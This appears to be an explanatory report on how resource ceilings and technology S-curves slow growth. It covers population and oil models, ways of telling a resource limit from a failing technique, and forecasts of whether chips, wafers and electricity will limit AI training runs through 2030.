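| Year | Utilisation | Growth of use, as a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 3.5-fold |
| 1 | 22% | 3.0-fold |
| 2 | 38% | 2.4-fold |
| 3 | 54% | 1.9-fold |
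| 5 | 68% | 1.6-fold |
| Long run | 71% | 1.5-fold |

In the long run, the growth of supply completely determines the growth of use, even though 29 per cent of the resource remains unused. An observer could easily take that unused share as proof that supply isn't the problem. If stronger demand raised potential growth from fourfold to tenfold a year, utilisation would climb to 82 per cent, but use would still end up growing 1.5-fold a year because the ceiling grows at that rate.

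Richerson and Boyd, in *Homage to Malthus, Ricardo, and Boserup*, reach the same conclusion about human populations. They argue that, over long periods, the rate at which technology raises the number of people the Earth can support must normally set the rate of population growth. They think the present is probably unique in human history, because technology has been raising the ceiling faster than populations can grow. In the formula, h then exceeds g, so utilisation falls towards zero and the brake gradually releases.

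A ceiling can also rise in bursts. Meyer and Ausubel (1999), in *Carrying capacity*, keep Verhulst's equation but replace the constant ceiling K with one that follows an S-curve of its own, as people invent and adopt technologies that lift the limit:

dP/dt = rP(1 − P/K(t)).

The population grows, levels off near the old ceiling, and starts growing again when the ceiling rises. The test cases are England and Japan. Marchetti, Meyer and Ausubel (1996), in *Human Population Dynamics Revisited with the Logistic Model*, had already fitted both countries with the sum of two logistic curves. For England, the medieval limit is 5 million people, and the industrial era adds another 48 million. For Japan, the first curve reaches 33 million before the country opened to Western technology in the 1860s, and the second adds 103 million afterwards.

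Raising a resource ceiling can greatly speed up growth. A population of 4.75 million under England's medieval limit uses 95 per cent of what is available, so it grows at 5 per cent of its potential rate. If the limit jumped to 53 million overnight, the same population would use only 9 per cent and grow at 91 per cent of its potential rate, 18 times as fast. The actual change took more than a century. But a technology whose relative growth rate is rising may have escaped an old limit, without any increase in its potential growth rate.

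The fits explain past growth better than they predict future growth. Marchetti and colleagues also fitted the population of the United States with four overlapping curves, each tied to a period of economic expansion. Almost any growth record can be fitted by adding enough ceilings, and they concede that other combinations fit equally well and that the method doesn't show what will come next.

A resource ceiling can also fall, as in Richerson and Boyd's model, where better technology raises the ceiling while pollution and the loss of non-renewable resources lower it. Their example is nitrogen, an essential nutrient for crops. When they wrote, industry relied heavily on fossil fuels to convert about 80 million tonnes a year from the air into usable form, compared with 90 to 140 million tonnes converted by natural processes on land. If those fuels ran short before an alternative was ready, the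 ceiling could drop below the size the population had already reached. The population would then decline, which cannot happen under Verhulst's fixed ceiling or a steadily rising one if the population starts below it.

### Hubbert's oil forecast

The best-known forecast from a fixed ceiling is about US oil production. Hubbert (1956), a geologist at Shell, presented it to the American Petroleum Institute in *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*. He expected production to follow a bell-shaped curve. The area under the curve equals all the oil that US wells will ever produce.

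Oil is used up when we use it, unlike chips or land, so the ceiling applies to cumulative production. If cumulative production follows a logistic curve, annual output peaks when half the oil is gone. Peak annual output is then the initial growth rate times the ultimate total, divided by four.

Hubbert used two estimates of that total, 150 and 200 billion barrels. The larger one put the peak in 1970, at 3 billion barrels a year, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *World peak oil production still years away*. A logistic curve with that total and peak has an initial growth rate of 6 per cent a year. Deming's *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory* gives Hubbert's full range for the peak as 1965 to 1970. Raising the estimate by a third therefore delayed the predicted peak by only about five years.

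Production did peak in 1970. The peak, 3.5 billion barrels a year, was higher than Hubbert had expected, but he had the date right. Output then declined for 38 years. It began to rise again in 2009, as companies learned to extract oil from shale, and passed the 1970 peak in 2018.

Deming concludes that these events effectively falsified the theory. He argues that it was flawed from the beginning, because Hubbert had conceded that a resource need not follow a single curve. Hubbert's other forecasts were less accurate. *M. King Hubbert, “Peak Oil,” and U.S. Energy Policy* lists his predictions that US natural gas production would peak in 1975 and world oil production in about 1995. Later production exceeded both peaks.

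Even so, the limit on US oil was real for nearly four decades, and someone planning ten years ahead in 1970 would have been wise to assume it. The weakness was in treating the total amount of recoverable oil as a fact about geology alone, when it also depended on drilling methods and prices. During the decline, no one could have predicted from production figures alone that the ceiling would later rise, because the figures fitted a fixed ceiling quite well.

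### Several resources under a minimum rule

When one resource can't replace another, the simplest model is Liebig's law of the minimum, which comes from agricultural chemistry. It holds that growth depends on the scarcest nutrient, however abundant the others are. Richerson and Boyd propose using it to find the tightest limit on human population. They begin with nitrogen, suggest repeating the analysis for water, farmland and energy, and add that political conflict might be a tighter limit than any natural resource.

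If use of a resource grows at g and its ceiling at h, the resource runs out of room after

t = ln(Rmax/R) / (g − h)

years, provided that g is larger than h. The resource with the smallest t is the first to limit growth. It may not be the one with the highest utilisation today, because a resource with plenty of room can run out sooner if its supply is growing slowly.

In an invented example, developers' use of both chips and electricity quadruples every year. They start by using 50 of the 100 units of chips available, and chip supply doubles every year. They also use 20 of the 100 units of electricity available, and electricity supply grows by 25 per cent a year. Chip use reaches supply after ln(2)/(ln(4) − ln(2)), or exactly one year. Electricity use would reach supply after ln(5)/(ln(4) − ln(1.25)), or about 1.4 years.

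| Year | Chips used / available | Electricity used / available | Growth of use from then on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 / 100 | 20 / 100 | 4-fold a year |
| 1 | 200 / 200 | 80 / 125 | 2-fold a year |
| 1.95 | 386 / 386 | 155 / 155 | 1.25-fold a year |
| 3 | 488 / 800 | 195 / 195 | 1.25-fold a year |

After the first year, the use of both resources can grow only as fast as chip supply. This postpones the electricity shortage from year 1.4 to year 1.95. Unused chips then accumulate, and by year 3 developers can power only 61 per cent of their chips. Annual growth falls from fourfold to twofold when chips become the bottleneck, and to 1.25-fold when electricity does.

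Now suppose a new factory removes the chip shortage in year 1. Use continues to grow fourfold until electricity runs short in year 1.4. By year 3 use is 9.8 times its starting level, the same as it would have been without the new factory, because electricity limits use in both cases. Relieving one bottleneck brings only a temporary gain if another soon follows.

The steps are sharp because this version of the rule lets resource use grow at full speed until a resource runs out. A modeller who expects shortages to take effect gradually could use Verhulst's factor for the resource with the smallest free share, which would round off the steps. The rule would exaggerate the slowdown wherever developers can partly replace a scarce resource with a plentiful one.

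### The models compared

The table adds Verhulst's and Orban's formulas for comparison.

| Model | What slows down | When slowing starts | Does growth stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verhulst's factor, fixed ceiling | Relative growth rate | Mainly in the last few doublings | Yes, at the ceiling |
| Orban's formula, fixed ceiling | Third derivative of capability | Mostly after use reaches the ceiling | No, acceleration becomes constant |
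| Logarithmic ceiling | Relative growth rate of efficiency | At once | Yes, but very gradually |
| Adjustment costs | New capacity per dollar | Whenever expansion is fast | No |
| Depreciation with capped production | Net growth of the stock | At once | Yes, when losses equal production |
| Heat cap | Growth of usable compute | Within a factor of ten or so of the cap | Yes, for usable compute |
| Steadily rising ceiling | Relative growth rate | As utilisation rises | No, it falls to the ceiling's growth rate |
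| Ceiling that rises in bursts | Relative growth rate | Near each temporary ceiling | Only until the ceiling rises again |
| Minimum rule | Use of all the resources together | When the first resource runs out | Only if the scarcest resource stops growing |

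## How does a resource limit differ from the S-curve of a single technology?

Progress can also slow when resources are plentiful, because a technique's performance flattens as it nears its own limits. This flattening, called paradigm saturation, can look exactly like a resource limit on a chart of performance over time. But the remedy is a new technique rather than more of a scarce resource such as chips.

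### The S-curve of a single technique

The management consultant Richard Foster popularised the S-curve of technology in the 1980s. He plotted a technology's performance against the effort put into developing it, such as money spent on research. Early effort achieves little because developers are still learning the basics. Later effort brings large gains, which then shrink as the technology nears a physical limit.

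Suppose a laboratory spends 10 million dollars on each of three rounds of work on a lamp. The first raises its efficiency from 1 to 5 per cent, the second to 30, and the third to 34. The third round shows saturation. If the laboratory had run out of money after the second round, efficiency would have stayed at 30 per cent, and a chart against time would have looked almost as flat. On Foster's chart, which plots performance against effort, the line would have ended on its steep part.

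A different S-curve describes how a new technique takes over a market. *A simple substitution model of technological change* (Fisher and Pry, 1971) reported that a model with a few simple assumptions fitted a wide variety of substitutions well. In the logistic form of such a model, the ratio of the new technique's market share to the old one's grows exponentially. If that ratio doubles every two years, a technique with 10 per cent of the market has 47 per cent after six years and 88 per cent after twelve. Market share cannot exceed 100 per cent, so the curve flattens when nearly everyone has switched, even if the technique is still improving fast.

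These forecasts can fail even when the ceiling is known. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) describes a 1980s chart that applied such curves to the world's energy sources and showed natural gas gradually replacing oil. Twenty years later, coal still held a share of the market that the chart had assigned to gas. Modis, a physicist and forecaster, still regards such curves as a natural law of growth in competition.

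A plateau doesn't prove that a technique is exhausted. Sood and Tellis, who study competition between technologies, found long periods without improvement followed by large jumps. Gas-discharge lighting stagnated and fell behind arc-discharge lighting, then improved substantially after almost 20 years and regained the lead. In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, Sood, James and colleagues (2012) turned this pattern into a forecasting model called Step And Wait and tested it against smooth rules such as Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

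### Kurzweil's envelope

Progress as a whole can continue if engineers switch to a new technique whenever gains from the old one level off. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that successive S-curves form an exponential envelope, a smooth curve drawn over all of them. His main evidence is the speed per thousand dollars of 49 calculators and computers, which span five techniques: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. By his figures, speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

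Resources have a larger part in this argument than the image of an envelope suggests. In Kurzweil's simplest model, computing power per dollar, V, is proportional to knowledge of how to build computers, and knowledge grows in proportion to V. That gives an ordinary exponential. To reproduce the shrinking doubling times, he adds spending on computation, N, which grows exponentially too. Knowledge then grows in proportion to N × V, so

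(1/V) · dV/dt = kN,

where k is a constant. Twice the spending gives twice the relative growth rate. If spending stopped growing, the relative growth rate would stop rising and the curve would go back to an ordinary exponential.

Kurzweil anticipates the objection that exponential growth runs out of resources, as it does for rabbits in a new habitat. He answers that technology depends on two relatively unbounded resources: the ever better tools that each generation passes to the next, and human ingenuity combined with changing markets. He accepts that matter and energy set a final limit on computing, but expects nobody to approach it this century. His answer doesn't address how fast people can build power stations and chip factories, which can slow growth long before matter or energy runs out.

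### Why the envelope can bend

Orban distinguishes his resource damping from the S-curve of a single paradigm, and cites Kurzweil's envelope to show that progress can outlast any one technique. He attributes the damping to system-wide interactions but doesn't describe them. The most plausible explanation is that successive techniques share inputs. A new kind of AI model escapes the limits of the old kind, but it may depend on the same data centres, electricity, budget and people.

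Suppose engineers replace their chip design every five years, and each design does ten times as much work per unit of electricity as the one before. Better designs alone then multiply output by an average of 1.58 a year. If the electricity supply also doubles every year, output grows 3.2-fold a year. Once the supply stops growing, output grows only 1.58-fold a year. New designs still arrive every five years and are still ten times as efficient as the last, but output now takes 18 months to double instead of seven.

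A new technique can escape a resource limit if it needs much less of the scarce input or uses a different one. *Technological Progress is a Stack of S-Curves*, from the newsletter The Diff, credits this kind of substitution with keeping economies growing while they deplete natural resources. It also notes that new products rely on layers of infrastructure, much of it built for other purposes. A technique that needs its own infrastructure may therefore escape a shortage only after a long delay.

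Modis agrees with Kurzweil that S-curves follow one another, but his more general objection is that their envelope is also an S-curve. For example, chemists discovered the stable elements in four phases over three centuries, and together the phases trace a larger logistic curve. In his construction, the individual curves become larger and last longer until the envelope's midpoint, then become smaller and shorter. When a curve lasts only 41 per cent as long as the longest one, the envelope has reached 80 per cent of its ceiling.

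Kurzweil and Modis interpret the shortening intervals between paradigm shifts in opposite ways. Kurzweil estimates that the interval halves every decade and sees this as acceleration, while Modis sees shortening cycles as a sign of exhaustion. Data on the size of the gains could help settle the disagreement. If each new technique multiplies performance by as much as the last one did, in less time, progress is speeding up. If the gains shrink along with the intervals, the envelope of successive S-curves may be flattening.

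Modis applied his rule to Microsoft Windows. Vista had lasted 57 per cent as long as Windows XP before its successor appeared, and he expected 53 per cent for Windows 7, so he judged the technology 69 to 80 per cent exhausted. This is weak evidence because release dates also depend on commercial plans. He also argues that a growth process can't seriously affect society until it has reached roughly a tenth of its ceiling, so an exponential with visible effects has at most about fourteenfold growth left. But exponential growth looks much the same at 0.1 per cent of a ceiling as at 1 per cent, and the size of its social effects doesn't show where the ceiling is.

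Kurzweil accepts a final limit, so the two disagree about its timing. Fitting curves to past output won't settle that. The blog post *All Exponentials are Eventually S-Curves* takes a more useful approach by requiring a growth model to include the relevant inputs and how fast they run out.

### Two causes, one curve

A simple formula separates the inputs from the technique:

growth of performance = elasticity × (growth of resources + growth of efficiency).

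All three growth rates are continuous. Efficiency is how much developers get out of each unit of resource. The elasticity relates performance to effective resources (resources multiplied by efficiency), and its value depends on how performance is measured. A resource limit slows the growth of resources, whereas paradigm saturation lowers the elasticity because each further increase in effective resources improves performance less.

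Suppose resources grow fourfold a year, efficiency grows threefold and the elasticity is 1. The continuous rates are 1.39 and 1.10, which add up to 2.48, or twelvefold growth in performance. If resource growth slows to twofold, the sum falls to 1.79, or sixfold growth. If both inputs instead keep their original growth rates but the elasticity is 0.72, the rate is 0.72 × 2.48, which is also 1.79.

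| Case | Resources, per year | Efficiency, per year | Elasticity | Performance, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the slowdown | 4-fold | 3-fold | 1 | 12-fold |
| Resource limit | 2-fold | 3-fold | 1 | 6-fold |
| Failing technique | 4-fold | 3-fold | 0.72 | 6-fold |
| Slower efficiency gains | 4-fold | 1.5-fold | 1 | 6-fold |

Performance data alone cannot distinguish the last three cases. The Systems Thinker's *S-shaped Growth and the Law of Diminishing Returns* likewise notes that two different underlying structures can produce the same S-shape.

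The two cases lead to different forecasts. If the technique is failing, a new one that restores the elasticity to 1 brings back twelvefold growth. Under a resource limit the elasticity is already 1, so a new technique would have to make up for the missing resources. Efficiency would have to grow sixfold a year instead of threefold to restore twelvefold growth, for as long as the shortage lasts.

### Telling the causes apart

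The most direct way to tell a resource limit from an S-curve is to measure the inputs. If developers' use of chips and electricity used to quadruple each year and now only doubles, a resource limit is a plausible cause, but developers may also have slowed their buying because they expect less benefit. If their use still quadruples each year, a shortage of those inputs can't explain the slowdown in progress.

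Comparing performance at matched inputs tests the technique itself. A researcher can train several systems of the same design with different amounts of compute to measure the elasticity of performance with respect to compute. With an elasticity of 1, ten times the compute gives ten times the performance, and with an elasticity of 0.72, it gives 5.2 times. Training old and new designs with the same compute measures the gain in efficiency. That gain can grow with scale, as it did in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, so comparing small systems could underestimate the gain for large ones.

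Prices give a third kind of evidence, and they are easier to interpret alongside sales. Rising prices with flat sales suggest that producers can't deliver more and buyers are bidding against each other for what there is. When a technique stops yielding gains, buyers want less of its inputs, so prices and sales both tend to fall. Long contracts can hide a shortage for a while, and a seller with few competitors can charge high prices even when there is no shortage.

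### A benchmark at its maximum

Measured progress can also flatten because scores are approaching the test's maximum. No system can score above 100 per cent, and any errors in the answer key lower the practical maximum. Orban suggests using data from before saturation, moving to harder benchmarks or combining several benchmarks into one index.

Suppose a system's ability doubles every year, and its odds of answering a question correctly are proportional to its ability.

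| Year | Ability | Score | Gain in score, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | – |
| 1 | 2 | 67% | 17 |
| 2 | 4 | 80% | 13 |
| 3 | 8 | 89% | 9 |
| 4 | 16 | 94% | 5 |

The score follows an exact logistic curve even though ability grows exponentially and neither resources nor the technique has slowed down. On a harder test where the same system had odds of 1 to 100 in year 0, its score would rise from 1 to 14 per cent over the same four years, and its yearly gains would still be increasing.

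If a researcher switches to a harder benchmark and joins its scores to the old one's, the curve may jump or drop at the join because the questions have changed. Taking the third derivative magnifies such breaks, so a poorly joined series could easily produce a false jolt.

| Cause of the flat curve | Use of resources | Performance at matched resources | Input prices | Result on a harder test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
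| Resource limit | Grows more slowly | Responds to extra resources as before | Usually rise | Slowdown remains |
| Failing technique | May keep growing | Responds less to extra resources | Fall if buyers lose interest | Slowdown remains |
| Full benchmark | Need not change | Appears flat on the old test | Need not change | Slowdown disappears |

### Why early estimates of a ceiling fail

Fitting a logistic curve to data from before the curve's midpoint rarely gives a reliable estimate of its ceiling. The table shows two logistic curves, with ceilings of 100 and 1,000, that both start at 1 and initially double every year.

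| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.5 | 7.9 | 6% |
| 4 | 13.9 | 15.8 | 13% |
| 6 | 39 | 60 | 53% |
| 10 | 91 | 506 | 455% |

At year 3 the levels differ by 6 per cent, although the ceilings differ tenfold. Measurement errors of 10 per cent would hide the difference in levels. A forecaster also has to estimate the initial growth rate from the same data, and a slightly lower growth rate with a higher ceiling can fit the early years about as well as the true values.

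*Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Debecker and Modis, 1994) used about 35,000 fits to simulated data to measure the error in estimates of an S-curve's ceiling. When the data covered at least half of the curve and each point was accurate to better than 10 per cent, the error was below 20 per cent with 90 per cent confidence. The simulated data came from logistic curves with fixed ceilings, so the result does not account for the risk that the real ceiling moves or that growth follows some other curve.

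The errors are much larger when there is less of the curve to fit. Modis fitted world population from the time of Christ to the year 2000 and found growth continuing until about 2700, with an uncertainty in the ceiling of up to 75 per cent either way. His central estimate is also unclear. He gives a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people but says the curve was 23 per cent complete, which implies a ceiling of only 26 billion, since about six billion people were alive in 2000. In the same work he fits the years 1900 to 2009 with a curve that flattens during this century, so changing the starting date moves the projected end of growth by centuries.

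Fitted ceilings also tend to be too low. Modis (2007) warns in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* that fitting programs generally flatten the curve as early as the procedure allows, and that noisy data make this worse. He compensates by running several fits with different weights on the data and keeping the highest reasonable ceiling. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18 per cent too low ten years later. His forecast for the internet was further off. In 2005 he expected use outside the United States and the European Union to level off at 33 per cent of the population within ten years. Well over half the world's people are now online, which would be impossible if that ceiling had held. He had allowed for a second wave of growth once poorer countries built the infrastructure, but the curve itself did not show it.

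These results weaken claims that AI has passed its point of fastest growth when those claims rest only on an S-curve fitted to capability data. They don't show that a ceiling is far away, because an early logistic curve looks exponential whether its ceiling is ten or a thousand times the current level.

### Processor clock speeds

In practice, a plateau can involve both a resource and a technique. A processor's clock speed is the number of cycles it completes each second, and for decades it rose as transistors shrank. In 2001 Kurzweil expected each doubling of the number of transistors to double their speed as well, quadrupling computing power. Clock speeds stopped rising at their old pace around 2004, mainly because of heat.

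A transistor's switching power is proportional to its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), the square of its voltage and the clock frequency. In each generation, engineers reduced a transistor's dimensions, capacitance and voltage to about 0.7 times their previous values and raised the frequency 1.4-fold. Power per transistor therefore fell to 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.4, or about half, of its previous value. Twice as many transistors fitted on the same area, so the heat per square millimetre stayed constant.

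That stopped working when engineers could no longer cut the voltage at the same pace, because transistors designed for lower voltages leaked too much current. At a constant voltage, each generation's power per transistor is 0.7 × 1 × 1.4 = 0.98 times the previous generation's, and the heat per square millimetre roughly doubles. Chips soon produced as much heat as a computer's cooling system could remove.

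Cooling capacity is a resource, and data on inputs would have shown its use reaching the limit. Engineers reached that limit because their method of making transistors more efficient had become less effective, which a comparison at equal power would have shown. The limit itself had not suddenly dropped. Either better cooling or a transistor that worked at lower voltages would have allowed faster clocks for a while.

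Clock speed was also becoming a poor measure of performance. According to a comment on *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a post on the forum LessWrong, newer processors outperform the Pentium 4 of about 2005 by as much as Moore's law would predict, even at clock speeds up to 50% lower. Part of the gain came from putting several processing units, or cores, on one chip, which works best when a program can divide its work among them. If a tenth of the work has to run in sequence, eight cores make the program 4.7 times as fast, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast. A forecast of computing power based on clock speed alone would have shown a plateau, even though performance kept improving for most users, if less evenly.

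### When a failing technique causes a shortage

The clock-speed case points to a serious objection to this distinction, which is that a failing technique can look like a resource shortage. When a technique starts to fail, developers may use more resources to keep up their rate of progress, and demand then rises until it reaches the resource limit.

Suppose developers want performance to grow sixfold every year, and efficiency grows threefold as before. They need to double their resources each year if the elasticity is 1, quadruple them if it is 0.72, and multiply them by 6.6 if it is 0.6. If supply can grow at most fourfold a year, performance keeps growing sixfold until the elasticity falls below 0.72. After that, growth slows, prices rise and every producer is working at full capacity. The shortage is real, but developers wouldn't have run into it if the technique had kept working as well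 as before.

Rising inputs can hide the failure for years. The essay *Long Stagnation* makes a similar point about research in general: the number of patents can keep growing while each research dollar achieves less, if investment or the number of researchers grows. A forecaster who watches only output would not notice the problem until inputs stopped growing fast enough, and would then probably blame the inputs.

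The objection is enough to defeat the price test, because prices can rise even when the technique is the underlying problem. It also shows that a slowdown can't always be divided cleanly between the two causes. Suppose resource growth falls from fourfold to twofold while the elasticity falls from 1 to 0.72. The continuous growth rate of performance drops from 2.48 to 1.29, a loss of 1.19. Restoring either the resources or the elasticity alone would recover 0.50 of that, and the remaining 0.19 returns only if both are restored. Each cause therefore accounts for 42 per cent of the loss if it is restored first and 58 per cent if it is restored second.

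The comparison at matched inputs still works despite this objection. Researchers could measure the elasticity falling from 1 to 0.72 in systems trained with known amounts of compute, whatever happened to the price of chips. If they repeated the comparison every year, they could see the technique weakening before the shortage began, while its developers were still compensating with more resources.

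## How close is AI to its limits on chips and electricity?

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published in August 2024, forecast how much developers could get of AI's main inputs, chips and electricity. The compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that pace, the largest run of 2030 would take about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, some 10,000 times as much as OpenAI's GPT-4 of 2023. Epoch AI concluded that such a run was likely to be feasible. Chips and grid connections are now scarce, but on most assumptions the supply that forecasters expect by 2030 would be enough for a run of that size.

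### Epoch AI's four ceilings

Epoch AI estimated the supply of each input in 2030, then calculated the largest training run that one company's plausible share could support. It assumed that a run lasts two to nine months and that one company can obtain 10 to 40 per cent of the world's AI chips.

| Limit | Supply in 2030 | Largest run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
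| Power across several regions | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | Equivalent of 20–400 million Nvidia H100s | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The H100 was the leading AI chip of 2024. A token is a word or part of a word. Latency matters because some training steps must wait for earlier ones to finish. Developers can process more data in parallel, but the returns diminish beyond a certain point. Even the lowest ceiling set by latency is 15 times the size of the forecast run, so latency is unlikely to be the first limit.

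Data looked like a tighter limit. The indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens, some 30 times the largest known training set. Training a model 30 times larger on 30 times the data takes 900 times the compute, or at most 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is less than half the compute of the forecast training run, so developers would have to add images, video or AI-generated data. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, gave a better outlook for data. Models that learn to reason can produce much of their own training material, so developers can partly replace scarce human text with compute.

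Epoch AI estimated the power needed for a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by scaling up from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s. Each chip needs up to 1,700 watts, including cooling and other equipment, so Meta's cluster needed 27 MW. The larger run would take 5,000 times as much computation, but Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, simpler arithmetic to double that gain, and runs to last three times as long. Power demand would therefore grow by a factor of 5,000/24, or about 200, to roughly 6 GW.

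Epoch AI expected US data-centre capacity to grow by 15 per cent a year, from about 40 GW to 90 GW in 2030. Other services would use 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the largest company had a third of that and put 80 per cent of its share into one training run, the run would have 8 GW, only a little more than the 6 GW it would need. Epoch AI thought power would probably be the first limit, followed by chips.

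### The trend since the forecast

Training compute stayed on trend at least into 2025. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by the US electricity research institute EPRI and Epoch AI, estimates that training xAI's Grok 3 took about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 20 times as much as GPT-4, which came out two years earlier. If training compute kept growing fourfold a year, it would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in the second half of 2029.

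The electricity estimate has gone up, though. The largest runs of 2025 drew 100 to 150 MW, and EPRI and Epoch AI expect the largest to draw 4 to 16 GW by 2030. The estimate rose mainly because many runs already last more than 100 days, and developers don't want to wait much longer before adopting newer methods. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, chip efficiency 1.4-fold and run length 1.15-fold, power demand grows 4.5/(1.4 × 1.15), or 2.8-fold a year. In its summary of the study, Epoch AI cautions that it did not model in detail whether anyone could supply that much power.

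Chips may run short sooner than the 2025 reports imply. Epoch AI estimates in *AI in 2030* that one leading training run uses about 2.5 per cent of the installed capacity of top AI chips. It expects that capacity to grow 2.3-fold a year and the largest runs to grow four- to fivefold, and notes that runs have room to grow faster than total capacity. The table shows how quickly they would use up that room by the end of 2029. The last row uses the faster chip growth that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

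| Largest run grows, per year | Installed chips grow, per year | Share of installed chips in one run, end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5-fold | 2.3-fold | 45% |
| 4-fold | 2.3-fold | 27% |
| 4.5-fold | 3.3-fold | 9% |

Epoch AI assumed in 2024 that a single company would own at most 40 per cent of all AI chips and use 80 per cent of those for training, so one training run could use at most 32 per cent of all AI chips. The first row exceeds that limit, so on those figures the training trend would have to slow in 2029. With the faster chip growth, it could continue well beyond 2030.

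### Wafers, packaging and memory

To make an AI chip, a manufacturer prints logic circuits on silicon wafers. Memory companies supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that deliver data to the logic quickly. Advanced packaging then joins the logic and memory in one unit. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, prints the logic wafers and packages the chips with a process called CoWoS.

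Packaging and memory were the bottlenecks when Epoch AI made its forecast. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) was nearly sold out until 2026. TSMC could package 14,000 to 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023. It planned to reach about 34,000 a year later and then grow by 60 per cent a year through 2026, which would bring it to about 87,000 by the end of that year, six times the 2023 level. Logic wafers seemed plentiful, since the 2 million H100s expected in 2024 would take only about 5 per cent of TSMC's capacity on the 5-nanometre process. (The nanometre labels name generations of chip technology, and smaller numbers are newer.) Epoch AI expected the output of leading-edge wafers to grow by only 5 to 20 per cent a year, compared with 30 to 100 per cent for AI chips.

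By late 2026, TSMC's clearest warnings were about the supply of wafers. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), its chief executive, C.C. Wei, described plans to add three 3-nanometre factories and convert 5-nanometre tools to 3-nanometre production. *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"* (박, 2026), a Korean report on the next earnings call, in October, quotes the company as saying that demand for AI chips exceeded supply and that 2027 would be tighter still. TSMC was less worried about packaging. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* quotes its finance chief as saying that demand for CoWoS packaging remained strong and that the company would ensure sufficient capacity.

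Logic wafers can be in short supply even though the largest AI chip designers used only about 12 per cent of advanced logic dies in 2025, because phones, laptops and ordinary servers take much of the rest. If the designers' use grew by 60 per cent in 2026 and total output by 15 per cent, their share would still be only 17 per cent. "Advanced" also covers several generations of technology, so the shortage could be limited to some of them. TSMC is expanding 3-nanometre production specifically to meet demand for AI.

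AI companies can get more chips without any new factories by outbidding other buyers, which can make products such as phones more expensive. This is probably happening already. TSMC's revenue from high-performance computing, which includes AI chips and other processors, rose by 20 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, while its smartphone revenue fell by 4 per cent. TSMC also reported that rising component prices were hurting consumer electronics.

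Prices and revenue support the claim of a shortage. 박 reports that TSMC's capacity has historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage each year, yet its dollar revenue is set to grow by 44 per cent in 2026. If capacity grew by 8 per cent, revenue per unit of capacity would have to rise by a third. Some of that rise comes from newer, more expensive chips and fuller factories rather than scarcity pricing. TSMC also has a commercial interest in describing demand as strong, especially when investors are nervous, but it is backing its view with a 2026 capital budget of $60 billion to $64 billion.

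Memory may be as scarce as wafers. TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* reports steep increases in the prices of graphics chips and memory, with relief expected in late 2027 or early 2028. But wafers are the most likely bottleneck for now, because the evidence of their scarcity is more direct, coming from the company that makes them.

New wafer capacity will arrive in stages. 聯合新聞網's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看*, a Taiwanese summary of TSMC's October investor call, says that the company expects its 2-nanometre capacity to more than double in 2027. TSMC also expects its second Arizona factory to start volume production in the third quarter of that year, and another 3-nanometre factory in Taiwan to follow in the first half of 2028. Limited supplies of chip-making equipment could delay this expansion. TSMC foresaw no bottlenecks in July, but by October it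 was describing the equipment supply as tight.

### Electricity in the country and at the site

The United States has about 1,200 GW of generating capacity. AI data centres had about 5 GW in 2025, or 0.4 per cent of that, and the 50 GW that EPRI considers possible by 2030 would be about 4 per cent. AI could reach a limit even at these small shares, because each data centre needs firm power (power the supplier can deliver at any hour) at its site by the date its chips arrive.

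A transmission line takes about ten years to build and a transformer up to two, according to Epoch AI's 2024 study. A gas or solar plant can be built in less than two years, but new power plants spend an average of five years in the queue for a grid connection. Transmission work can take three to five times as long as building some large data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, which reports on the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook 2026*.

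Utilities also have trouble telling which connection requests are real. TechRadar's *'How do you know what's real?'* reports that developers have requested 1,066 GW of connections for US data centres, or 83 per cent of the country's utility-scale generating capacity. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects utilities to commit to about 28 per cent of this. Many developers file the same project with several utilities to see which can connect it first, and others are speculating on land. When the utility company Exelon began to require financial guarantees, the data-centre load it classed as high-probability fell from 18 GW to about 11 GW.

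Queues therefore exaggerate demand, but some regions are short of power. PJM, the largest US grid operator, buys commitments from power plants to be available in future years. In its summer 2026 auction, the price reached the cap for the third time in a row, and the commitments still fell 6.8 GW short of the reliability target.

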